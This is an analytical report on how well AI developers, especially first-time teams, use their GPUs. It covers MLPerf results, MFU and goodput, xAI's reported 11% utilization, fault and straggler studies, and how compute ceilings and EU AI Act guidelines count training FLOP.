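The figures come from Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* and Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0*, posts in which the two cloud companies present their own results. Eight organisations submitted results on the GB300, but Lambda's list leaves out CoreWeave, Oracle and Dell, so the full spread may be wider. Nebius had the fastest of 11 entries for Llama 3.1 8B on servers with eight B300 chips, but its post gives no times for the other ten.

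Results on AMD's chips were nearly as close. AMD (2026) reports that ten partners came within 6% of its own times on two language-model tests. One of them, the cloud company Vultr, had never entered MLPerf Training before.

The 2% to 6% spread is much smaller than the gaps between finished training runs because entrants can copy the vendors' setups. AMD publishes preconfigured software packages for its entries, and NVIDIA has published step-by-step instructions for reproducing its own. Entrants who start from the same package mostly test whether they can install it correctly on healthy machines. A new team training a standard model on a rack or less can therefore get nearly all of the vendor's speed, but the benchmark can't show how the same operators would do with a model that has no package. Entry is also voluntary, so poor times may be missing from the results.

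The tests are also too short to reveal differences in recovery. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 entry, from CoreWeave, took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips, or about 276 GPU-hours. At one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, a run of that size has about a 1% chance of a fault. For Llama 3.1 8B on 72 chips, the chance is about one in 2,000. The short times are deliberate. MLCommons chose a "representative sliver" of full training for GPT-OSS 20B to keep the cost down, and xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* notes that the Llama 3.1 405B test trains between two checkpoints instead of from the beginning. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) calls the 8B test a good proxy for the performance of larger clusters. That may be true for computing speed, but a cluster's goodput over two months depends on interruptions, which almost never happen during the 12-minute test.

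The theory predicts the widest gaps at large scale, but the published results at that scale don't allow a comparison between operators. Microsoft's Azure had the fastest time for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips, and CoreWeave had the fastest for DeepSeek-V3 on the same number, but they used different chips and trained different models.

The chip and the software version made much more difference than the operator. NVIDIA reported that training Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips took 269 minutes with its Hopper generation and 121 with Blackwell, a factor of 2.2. Lambda's training time for Llama 3.1 8B on the same 72-chip system fell from 14.25 minutes to 11.59 between two rounds of the benchmark, a 23% speedup that the company attributes to software alone. That speedup was about ten times the spread among the five operators in the later round.

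### A newcomer's run beside the vendor's on the same chip

DeepSeek-V3, as tuned by NVIDIA, can be roughly compared with Beam because both are mixture-of-experts models and both ran on GB300 chips. NVIDIA reports 6,338 tokens per second per chip, which is about 1,410 TFLOP/s of useful work at six operations per active parameter per token. Beam's steady MFU of 21% corresponds to about 470 TFLOP/s, counted the same way, so NVIDIA got about three times as much useful work from each chip.

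Much of that gap has causes other than skill. NVIDIA used 8-bit arithmetic, which could at most roughly double the speed of Reflection's mainly 16-bit training. A full doubling would leave a factor of 1.5. The benchmark run was also short, NVIDIA could pick its best configuration, and Reflection may have trained with an earlier version of the software. However, Reflection's 21% already excludes all its downtime and the slow periods after restarts. A fair estimate is that the best computing speed anyone has achieved on that chip is 1.5 to 3 times that of a capable first-time team, and most experienced developers would fall somewhere in between.

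Even NVIDIA's engineers were well short of that speed three months earlier, at 1,298 TFLOP/s per chip by their own count, compared with 1,648 afterwards. Rewriting the code so that the GPU no longer had to wait for the server's main processor, together with merging kernels, raised speed by more than 8%. Overlapping the exchange of data between experts with computation added another 8%, faster routing of tokens 5%, and a more even division of the layers 4%. On GPT-OSS 20B, the rewrite and the merged kernels together raised speed by 93%. Software for mixture-of-experts models evidently still has large inefficiencies, which a newcomer would struggle to remove. But NVIDIA puts such improvements into its public software, so a team that starts a few months later gets them without doing the work itself.

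### How quickly teams improve

All of these improvements happened on fixed hardware, and most come with dates:

| Who and where | What improved | Before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIGMA*, 2,048 chips | MFU | 9.9% | 21.1% | 12 weeks |
| *SIGMA*, up to 2,144 chips | Average recovery | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes | 4 months |
| NVIDIA, GB300 | Useful speed per chip, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,298 TFLOP/s | 1,648 TFLOP/s | 3 months |
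| Lambda, 72 GB300 | Time to train Llama 3.1 8B | 14.25 minutes | 11.59 minutes | 7 months |
| AMD, MI355X | Speed on Llama 3.1 8B | – | 13% higher | 7 months |

Teams with a poor starting point improved fastest. Microsoft doubled its MFU in three months, while the chip makers and Lambda, which began with well-tuned software, gained 13% to 27% in three to seven months. The gains at Reflection and on Apertus, also within a single project, fit this pattern. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* reports a 2.11-fold rise in MFU for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 servers from tuning that left the model unchanged. Lambda sells computing time and gives no starting figure or duration, but a twofold gain on just 128 chips suggests that default settings can halve throughput even for a standard dense model.

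The number of engineers this takes is much less clear, because none of these sources gives person-months. *MegaScale* has 32 co-authors, and *SIGMA* names about 45 contributors, nearly half of whom were interns, outside contractors or people who have since left. These lists probably include people who did little of the tuning and leave out others who kept the machines running.

Microsoft's team spent some of its time rediscovering known problems. Jiang and colleagues had described the trouble with Python's memory clean-up in early 2024, and Megatron-LM had an option to control it, but Microsoft's team learned of it only in 2025, from a language model it was using for diagnosis. In the same exercise, the team found leftover cached files filling the servers' memory, a problem much like one the Apertus team had on Alps. Fixing both raised average throughput from 85% to 98% of its peak, a gain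 of about 15%. Experience or a good checklist would have saved the team time.

A run that would take 75 days at Microsoft's final MFU of 21% would take 160 days at the initial 9.9%. If the team started at once and MFU rose evenly over the first 12 weeks, the run would take about 97 days, or 30% more chip time than a fully tuned one. However, developers can't make some improvements after the start, since removing a layer, for example, means training a different model. Tuning first on a few chips takes less chip time. Microsoft's engineers searched for the best parallel layout on 16 chips and then tried only the most promising ones on the large cluster. They still lost 15 days to bad initial values, which tests on 16 chips would not have revealed.

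## What studies of whole GPU fleets show

Some companies measure utilization across every chip they operate. These fleet-wide figures include the ordinary jobs that technical reports leave out, so they might show how well a typical team uses its chips. They also include a lot of activity unrelated to final training runs.

### How a fleet figure differs from the MFU of one run

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's AI chips, divides a fleet's efficiency into three parts. Scheduling goodput is the share of time when all the chips a job needs are available at once. Runtime goodput falls when a job has its chips but waits for data or checkpoints. Program goodput measures how well the code uses the chips while it runs, and is the only part that resembles MFU.

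A hypothetical company with a well-tuned flagship run can therefore have a low fleet figure:

| What the chips are doing | Share of the fleet | MFU | Contribution to the fleet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship training run | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Experiments and debugging | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Idle or under repair | 15% | 0% | 0 points |

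The fleet's average utilization is 19.5%. If the flagship run ends and its chips sit idle until the next one starts, the average drops to 7.5%, even though the engineers' skill hasn't changed.

Reinforcement learning has low utilization because the model first has to write answers for a program to score, and it writes them one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads every active parameter from memory (two bytes in a 16-bit format) and performs two operations with it, or one operation per byte. The example chip from the theory section needs 333 operations per byte to stay busy, so it would run at 0.3% of its peak. Writing 64 answers at once would raise this to at most 19%.

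Kokolis and colleagues report average utilization of 83% and 85% for Meta's two research clusters, which appears to be the share of GPUs that jobs occupied. Small jobs took up much of that capacity. The clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used about 150 million GPU-hours, or fewer than 40 each on average. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total and used 12% of the GPU resources. The researchers left out MFU because it is difficult to apply across a whole cluster, where each job would need its own count of operations. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that Cast AI found 5% average GPU utilization in corporate cloud clusters, but that figure does not cover large training runs.

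### The xAI memo

The best-known fleet figure comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. In April, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described a memo in which Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, called the training performance of the company's computing systems "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gives no percentage.

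The percentage comes from Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information. A person who had seen the data in an internal memo told her that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks. The company had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told her that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but called 11% "appallingly low". The researcher was especially surprised because xAI has a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way NVIDIA recommends.

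The reported target of 50% appears in a Wccftech article by Mujtaba, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, which gives no source or date for it. The article also compares xAI's 11% with 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's. The Meta and Google figures almost certainly come from single training runs, of Llama 3 and PaLM, so comparing them with a figure for xAI's whole fleet is invalid.

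A fairer comparison is NVIDIA's average of about 25% across 608 production jobs. That average excludes idle chips, so the comparison still favors NVIDIA, but it reduces xAI's apparent shortfall from a factor of four to 2.3. Mujtaba also equates 11% of 550,000 GPUs with about 60,000 GPUs' worth of work, which assumes that a well-run chip reaches 100% of its peak. At an MFU of 40%, the same work would take about 150,000 GPUs.

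### Why xAI's figure was so low

One explanation is immature software. In a post quoted in *xAI and 10X Training* (Costello, 2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX had nearly finished its own training software, designed for 220,000 GB300 chips, and that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, a public framework, on large runs. Since MFU cannot exceed 100%, a gain that large would require the existing software to achieve less than 10%. Such a low figure is possible, since Microsoft's team started at 9.9% on its unfamiliar chips. But Musk was describing a potential gain, and nobody has published a measurement.

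Even if xAI's MFU rose to 50%, that would not prove that the company had become better at training. Ceramic, which Costello writes for and which sells competing training software, warns that engineers whose boss cares about MFU will enlarge the batch to raise it. An oversized batch wastes operations, so this is a bad choice for a developer whose compute is capped.

Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, instead blames the mix of chips, according to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design...* in Tom's Hardware. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, held roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a job that uses all three, the faster GB200s wait for the others. This can explain only a small part of the shortfall. If the GB200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak, as the closely related B200 does, and the H200 has the same peak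 as the H100, the data centre's total peak equals that of 246,000 H100s. In a job across all the chips, it would perform like 220,000 H100s, which would lower an MFU of 40% to about 36%. Operators can also avoid the loss by giving each job only one type of chip, as ByteDance's scheduler does. Tom's Hardware applies the 11% figure to Colossus 1 alone, whereas The Information gives it for xAI's chips as a whole.

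The distance between sites may have mattered more. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Croatian site Bug.hr (*SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*), SpaceX tried to join three campuses into one cluster, though two were more than ten miles from Colossus 1. Delays between the sites, made worse by outdated network equipment, held up training.

Palazzolo's own explanation is that research work is "bursty", with researchers using many GPUs at once and then leaving them idle while they study the results. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing The New York Times, reports that the Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half its capacity in 2025. If that was still true in spring 2026, and if the 11% counted every chip, the chips in use averaged more than 22%, about as much as Beam's steady MFU. Idle chips would then explain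 a factor of more than 2 in the 3.6-fold gap between 11% and 40%, leaving a factor of at most 1.8 for everything else. Both conditions are guesses, and Nicolls's complaint about training performance suggests that the software was slow too.

xAI was also not a newcomer. It had already trained several generations of its Grok models, so a low figure cannot be put down to a first attempt. It had lost many of the people who trained them, however. Business Insider counted eight founding engineers who had left since January, and Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". Experience can leave a company along with its staff.

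### Faults across a fleet

Studies of faults and slow jobs come from the operators' own records and give more detail than the xAI reports. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, classified the faults that struck ByteDance's training jobs over seven months in 2023:

| Type of fault | Share of faults | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inside a server | 55.8% | GPU memory errors (38.9%) |
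| Software inside a server | 28.0% | Crashes in programs on the GPU (14.6%) |
| Network between servers | 6.0% | A server that cannot be reached |
| Other | 10.3% | – |

A job had two faults a day on average. Finding the faulty server by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days. In one case, a data link inside one server slowed down and cut the network traffic of all 128 servers from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second. The job kept running, so no alarm went off. Engineers from the training, network, storage and hardware teams needed 40 minutes to find the server. At the paper's price of $2.48 per GPU-hour, the job's 1,024 GPUs cost about $1,700 in that time.

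Servers in one job should behave alike, so Minder, the tool that ByteDance built in response, compares their processor use, network traffic and other readings every second. It flags any server that differs from the rest for long enough to rule out a brief fluctuation. It reacts in 3.6 seconds on average, and about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. A first-time team without such a tool would have to search for faulty servers by hand, probably with fewer specialists than ByteDance had.

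The mix of faults is a poor measure of an operator's skill, because it depends on what the operator records. On the Solar Open cluster, faults in the links between GPUs were the most common (5 of 17), and only two faults were memory errors. Lablup attributes the contrast with ByteDance to differences in monitoring, observation period and job size. Lablup's engineers relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which do not record a failed network card or a slowed link inside a server. With only 17 faults, chance could also explain much of the contrast.

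### How much slow workers cost

Faults that slow a job without stopping it are harder to count, but three studies have tried. A study by Wu and colleagues, summarised by Lablup, covers clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines language-model training at ByteDance. The third study is *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025).

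| Study | Jobs | How often jobs were slowed | Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 27 large jobs | 59% of jobs | 34.59% average delay | Components that work but run slowly |
| Lin and colleagues | 3,079 | 42.5% of jobs | 10.4% of GPU-hours | Work divided unevenly |
| *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* | 350 | 65% of training steps | 24% of GPU resources | Processor and network limits |

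The 59% is the least certain of these numbers. Lin and colleagues note that the analysis of large jobs (512 to 1,024 GPUs) rests on only 27 job records. About 16 of the 27 were affected, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 75%. If the average delay applies to the affected jobs and all jobs were of similar size and length, stragglers wasted about 17% of GPU-hours.

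Lin and colleagues have by far the largest sample. They analysed jobs on at least 128 GPUs from January to May 2024, which together used about half of the GPU-hours ByteDance spent on language-model training. The software recorded when each operation began and ended in a tenth of the steps. The researchers then simulated each job again with comparable operations taking equally long, and compared the two times:

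$$\text{share of GPU-hours wasted} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{ideal}}}{T}$$

T is the simulated time of the job as it ran, and T_ideal is its time without stragglers. A job that takes 128 hours instead of 100 wastes 22% of its running time. The method cannot detect code that is equally slow on every chip, so the 10.4% is only part of what ByteDance could have saved.

Bad machines accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs. Most of the loss came from how people had set up the work. In 39.3% of jobs, the main cause was an overloaded last group of chips in the pipeline, as in Microsoft's first layout. In a test at ByteDance, that group also had to calculate the model's error, which took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Moving layers by hand made the job 9.9% faster.

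Texts of unequal length also caused some of the loss. The time a chip spends on attention grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much attention time as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Chips given the short texts finish early and wait. About 21% of the affected jobs showed this pattern, and these jobs took 1.34 times as long as they should have. A third common cause was uncoordinated pauses for Python's memory clean-up, which also slowed Beam and MegaScale.

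An inexperienced team could easily make any of these three mistakes, and they all take little effort to check for. In a slowed job, nearly every step was slow by about the same amount, so timing a few steps is enough to reveal the problem.

The studies disagree about communication. Lin and colleagues found that slow data exchange had little effect, while the 350-job study found communication stragglers in 83% of jobs and none from GPU computation. Lin and colleagues attribute their result to ample bandwidth, a cluster used only for training, and ByteDance's network tuning. ByteDance also screens out unhealthy servers. A newcomer on a shared or poorly tested cluster may therefore have hardware stragglers on top of the uneven division of work that ByteDance still had. When a bad machine did pass ByteDance's checks, the affected jobs ran at about a third of their proper speed.

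*Guard* (2026) describes a system that screens servers by monitoring them during training and testing suspect ones separately. With it, training steps became up to 70% more efficient, and the variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

### Newcomers are missing from the data

Fleet data cannot be used to compare experienced and first-time teams, because the fleets described here belong to companies such as ByteDance, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, which had all trained large models before. A first-time team usually rents one cluster for one run, so it has no fleet. The companies also measure different things, so ranking them against one another would mean little.

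ByteDance's data come closest to testing the effect of skill. Larger jobs have more chips that can fall behind, yet Lin and colleagues found no clear tendency for them to lose more time. They suspect this is because an on-call team watches the largest jobs and tunes them better. If so, the less closely watched jobs suggest what a team without such specialists might lose. In the worst tenth of all jobs, stragglers wasted at least 21.3% of the GPU-hours, making those jobs take at least 1.27 times as long as necessary. The researchers did not test their explanation, and even the less closely watched jobs ran on ByteDance's own software and carefully maintained machines.

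Fleet figures are also a poor basis for a newcomer's budget. If a planner used xAI's 11% as the delivered share, the hypothetical run of 10^25 FLOP would need 25 million GPU-hours, compared with 10.3 million at 27%. The higher estimate would wrongly count xAI's experiments and idle chips as part of the newcomer's run.

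## Practitioners' accounts of hiring, renting and copying experience

A first-time team can hire people who have trained large models before, rent a cluster that others maintain, and use public software and guides. Most of what outsiders know about how well this works comes from people who tried it. Their accounts are weaker evidence than run logs or tests on the same hardware, because engineers write from memory, seldom give a baseline figure, and often have a company to promote. But only these engineers can report which of their skills still worked after they moved to a new employer.

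### Hiring people from large laboratories

Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he co-founded the start-up Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024), he describes clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips that Reka leased from several providers. Some needed only minor fixes, while others failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. Quality varied even among clusters from the same provider, and Tay found it almost impossible to predict. MFU also differed from cluster to cluster. Because the same team used all of them, this rough comparison suggests that the cluster affects utilization a good deal, but Tay gives no MFU figures to show how much.

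Tay's years at Google helped little with these problems, because he had always used Google's own chips and NVIDIA's communication software was new to him. Reka also had to build its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and install its own file system. Tay recalls that jobs at Google hardly ever failed, and suspects that a dedicated hardware team shielded him from the faults. Large laboratories divide the work this way, so researchers who leave take their knowledge of models with them, but much of the knowledge of clusters stays with the operations staff. A new team that wants better goodput probably has to hire operations staff.

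Tay's experience did help Reka choose what to train. The company could not afford to test settings at one model size after another, so it changed many at once and relied on judgement. Tay credits the team's earlier work for a strong 21-billion-parameter model after very few test runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reports that the final run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Test runs took another 115,200, and a forced restart and debugging took 46,080, together adding 58%. Good judgement can save part of that extra compute, but the saving doesn't show up in the final run's MFU or goodput.

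Reflection is a more recent case. Although its founders came from Google DeepMind, Beam's published goodput was 73.2% until the relaunch. On this thin evidence, a first-time team with experienced hires seems much better than a novice team at choosing what to train, but only somewhat better at keeping an unfamiliar cluster running.

Experienced hires can also leave. Tay went back to Google after a year and a half, and in *Returning to Google DeepMind* he lists GPUs and infrastructure outside Google among the things he learned. Reka kept its tools and its other engineers, but Google now benefits from some of what Tay learned at Reka.

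### Renting a cluster that someone else maintains

In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 companies that rent out GPUs, based on hands-on tests and interviews with more than 140 customers. Their criteria include 99.9% uptime for single servers and 99% for racks, a response from support within 15 minutes at any hour, and automatic checks that take faulty servers out of use. Only CoreWeave reached the highest tier. Some companies installed Slurm, the standard job scheduler, for the first time about a week before handing over a test cluster. Five others provided a cluster on which the testers could not edit a file or run a Python program. A first-time team can therefore end up renting from a company that is also new to running training clusters.

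Uptime promises protect a large job less than they seem to. Some contracts promise that at least 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs will be available 95% of the time. A job on 4,096 GPUs needs 64 such racks. If each rack is up exactly as often as promised and racks fail independently, the share of time when all 64 are up is

$$0.95^{64} \approx 4\% \qquad \text{or, at 99\% uptime,} \qquad 0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$$

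At 95% uptime, about three racks would be down at any moment, and the provider would still be meeting its guarantee. The customer therefore needs spares, especially because restoring a rack after its internal cabling fails can take nine hours to several days. Leading providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2–6% of their servers ready as replacements.

SemiAnalysis' ratings are weak evidence of how often a long training run would be interrupted. The tests last about five days, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure reliability at scale over time. Many of the test clusters had only two or four servers. At one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of four eight-GPU servers has about a 12% chance of a fault in five days, so a good provider and a bad one would often look the same. CoreWeave advertises 96% goodput and up to 20% higher MFU. Its top rating makes good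 service likely, but the tests cannot confirm either figure.

Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, put a price on the differences for a 4,096-GPU training job on a cluster of 5,184. They call their results real-world data, but the inputs are assumptions informed by tests and interviews:

| | Gold-tier specialist | Large general cloud company | Silver-tier specialist |
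|---|---|---|---|
| How the job recovers | Moves work to a spare server | Copies the lost state from other GPUs | Restarts from a checkpoint |
| Time to notice a fault | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time to replace a server | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cost added by lost time | 6.1% | 10.5% | 20.9% |

Much of this gap comes from the recovery software, which the customer partly chooses, so the table overstates how much depends on the provider. The result also depends on the assumed failure rate. In the same article's second scenario, which covers small jobs, the silver-tier provider has a fault every 15,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 4,096-GPU job would stop every 3.7 hours. Noticing each fault and reloading the job would take 1.25 hours, which alone would add a third to the job's cost, so the 20.9% must be based on a lower failure rate. For jobs on 64 GPUs, lost time added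 less than 1% with any of the providers, which fits the prediction that the quality of operations matters mainly at scale.

### Copying software and guides

Public training software gives a newcomer fast kernels and tested ways of dividing a model among chips. Hugging Face counts 93,000 lines of code in Megatron-Core, the NVIDIA library at the core of Megatron-LM, and 7,000 in TorchTitan, which comes from the developers of PyTorch. It calls Megatron-LM well proven but hard for beginners, and TorchTitan easier to change but still less optimised for mixture-of-experts models. Experienced people build on public code too. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, began its training library as a copy of TorchTitan, and Reflection used Megatron-LM code for Beam. Such teams can still improve on public code, as MegaScale's lead over Megatron-LM shows.

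Teams also have to judge which public tools to use. TorchFT, an open-source add-on, lets a job continue when some of its servers fail, but it slowed training by more than 10% in SemiAnalysis' first tests. Restarting for 15 minutes after each failure wastes less time than that unless the job fails more often than every 2.5 hours. At one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, failures are that frequent only above about 12,000 GPUs. A newcomer that installed TorchFT on a smaller cluster because it sounded safer would probably lose time, unless its restarts were slow.

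Guides cover some of what the software leaves out. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the playbook draws on more than 4,000 scaling experiments on up to 512 GPUs. A team can read it for free instead of repeating the experiments.

Teams that write good guides can still have low utilization. Training SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens needed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. If its 384 GPUs were H100s, like those in Hugging Face's small tests, they averaged about 20% of their peak over the 30-day run. Rotaru reached an MFU of 52% with a model of similar size on four H100s. SmolLM3's batch of 2.3 million tokens gave each GPU only about 6,000 tokens per step, so exchanging data probably took much of the time. Hugging Face may have accepted the low utilization to finish sooner.

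Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* is the most detailed public account of preparing a cluster. Imbue, a small AI company, set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers with help from NVIDIA, Dell and the cloud provider Voltage Park. About a tenth of the servers failed to start. Cables inside a quarter of them needed refitting, and a design error had split the top level of the network into eight separate networks. Many faulty links behaved normally until they carried traffic. The engineers found them by sending as much data as possible through every port at once, then disabled the ports that failed.

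Imbue published its health checks as code. In Imbue's podcast discussion, the researcher Jonathan Frankle remarked that plenty of models were public but "Nobody's released this." Three lessons from these sources should save measurable time. The time estimates assume 4,096 GPUs and one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, or one every 7.3 hours.

1. Automate fault detection. Noticing a fault in 15 minutes instead of an hour saves 45 minutes per interruption, or about 10% of the chip time spent training.
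2. Keep spare servers. If the job waited eight hours for each repair, it would train less than half the time. Spares cost 2–6% of the cluster.
3. Find the bad servers first. Imbue expects about 3% of machines to break each week, mostly the same few again and again, so it built up a "golden" set of reliable ones. If removing the worst servers halved the number of faults, a job that lost 65 minutes per recovery, as Beam did, would lose 7% of its time instead of 13%.

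Imbue's 3% weekly breakdown rate means about 15 servers a week, or one breakdown per 45,000 GPU-hours. That is within the range for finished runs, so Imbue's lessons plausibly apply to other clusters, though Imbue doesn't report how much time its own checks saved.

### Does know-how stay with people or spread?

One side holds that the important knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot easily write it down. Tunstall, a co-author of Hugging Face's guide, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Each of Reka's clusters needed its own fixes, which would be useless elsewhere. Teams may also miss knowledge that has been published, as Microsoft did when it discovered the memory clean-up problem late.

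Knowledge also goes out of date as hardware changes. In an older GPU server, one fault disables eight GPUs, but in NVIDIA's newer racks it can disable 72. Nanos and colleagues report that stable firmware for some of the first of these racks arrived only six or seven months after they shipped, and that NVIDIA was still inventing repair tools as problems came up. Nobody could have hired someone who had years of experience with these machines. On this view, a developer learns by training models often and keeping its people together, which a newcomer cannot buy. xAI would be an example of what a developer loses when those people leave.

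Others hold that know-how spreads within months. Imbue's small team went from bare servers to a finished 70-billion-parameter model in "a few months". Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3 today. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas travel through gossip, job changes and public papers. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. These two examples concern model design, but a well-tuned kernel or a health check is easier to copy than an idea, because a team can run the code.

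Epoch AI doubts that the spread of knowledge could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, partly because leaders also learn from followers. That objection is weaker under a compute ceiling, because a newcomer only has to get close to a utilization level that has changed little since 2022. Epoch AI's other objection, that copying does not remove the cost of finding out what works, still applies, since the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

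A third explanation is that managers are mostly to blame. In *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters*, Costello (2025) estimates that only about 3% of Meta's GPU time goes into models it releases, and attributes most of the rest to idle clusters, badly planned jobs and skipped tests. The estimate rests on guesses about fleet size and counts all unreleased research as waste, and Costello's company sells training software. But if he is even partly right, experienced engineers and good software won't help a newcomer whose managers leave the chips idle.

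The first two views can be tested when an experienced team moves to another cluster. If know-how is tied to the cluster, the team should start with low goodput and climb again, whereas if it lies in people and software, the team should start near its old level. Tay's account supports the cluster view but has no numbers. A second test would compare a company's MFU on the same hardware before and after key staff leave. The xAI figures can't be used for this because there is no earlier figure to compare them with. A third test would compare first runs from successive years on clusters of similar size. If knowledge spreads, each year's runs should start at higher goodput than the last.

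For now, the two sides seem to be right about different kinds of knowledge. Teams that look for kernels, parallel layouts and checklists can adopt them quickly, but each team that uses a particular cluster has to find its faults again. Experience probably shortens that search, though no published account measures by how much. Reflection's next large model could provide the first good evidence. Goodput near 92% from the first week on a different cluster would show that the team's skill had transferred, while another start near 73% would suggest that much of it was specific to the old cluster.

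## What inexperience adds to the cost of reaching a compute ceiling

A first-time team can't calculate the cost of reaching a compute ceiling until it knows what counts toward the ceiling, even if it knows how well it will use its chips. Suppose two teams rent NVIDIA B300s, which have a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and train up to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The experienced team delivers 36% of peak (an MFU of 40% times a goodput of 90%), while the newcomer delivers 14%, as Reflection did with Beam.

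| What the ceiling counts | Experienced team | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that train the model | 3.4 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP of training | 8.8 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP of training |
| Chip capacity multiplied by time | 1.2 million GPU-hours for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training | 1.2 million GPU-hours for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training |

If the ceiling is measured in operations, both models get the same amount of training, but the first-time team pays about 2.6 times as much. If it is measured in capacity, both teams pay the same, but the first-time team's model gets 39% as much training.

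If a compute ceiling counts operations, a rich first-time team can make up for its inefficiency by buying more chip time. Under a ceiling on chip capacity, that extra time uses up the allowance, so only better engineering helps. A capacity limit also allows more training as engineers improve, since a team that raises the share of capacity it delivers from 36% to 48% can do a third more training within the same limit. The advantage of a capacity limit is that inspectors need to check only chips and hours.

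A meter built into the chips would give a result between the two. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware report its computation directly to an international agency. Such a meter would presumably count every operation, including recomputed ones and steps later lost in a crash. If a newcomer recomputed the whole forward pass and repeated a tenth of its steps, only about two-thirds of its metered operations would contribute to the trained model (three-quarters times nine-tenths).

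### How the EU guidelines count

The EU's AI Act does not cap training compute, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer of such a model has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain detailed rules for counting training compute that a treaty could use.

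Developers may choose between two methods. They can count the operations directly from the model's design, for example with the shortcut of six per parameter per token for large dense models. Or they can work backwards from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

N is the number of chips, L the time in use, H the peak FLOP/s and U the average utilization. Both methods estimate operations, so under a ceiling with these rules, a first-time team with a poorly tuned setup would pay more to reach it but could do just as much training. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, so a team that gets 8-bit training to work saves money but isn't allowed any more operations.

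The accuracy of the hardware method depends on the value used for U. The Commission's two worked examples both set U at 50%. Training Reflection's Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but with U at 50% the method would have given 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. A developer could also mistake U for the "GPU utilization" shown on a monitoring screen, which is often above 90%. That would raise the estimate for Beam to about 2.4 × 10^25.

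The design method can also overstate compute. Putting Beam's 501 billion total parameters into the six-per-parameter shortcut, instead of its 23.4 billion active ones, gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times too much. The Commission limits the shortcut to some dense models for this sort of reason, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from its research centre, lists complex architectures among the challenges of estimating compute. Under a real ceiling, a newcomer that overestimated its compute would stop training too early.

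The guidelines accept any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Under a hard ceiling, the true value behind a reported 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. That range is nearly a factor of two, about as large as the effect of experience.

Failed runs seem not to count toward the ceiling. Developers may leave out computation that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which appears to cover a run that a team abandons and restarts from scratch. They may also leave out the recomputation of activations to save memory. But they have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data they discard, so a team that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the computation for all 100.

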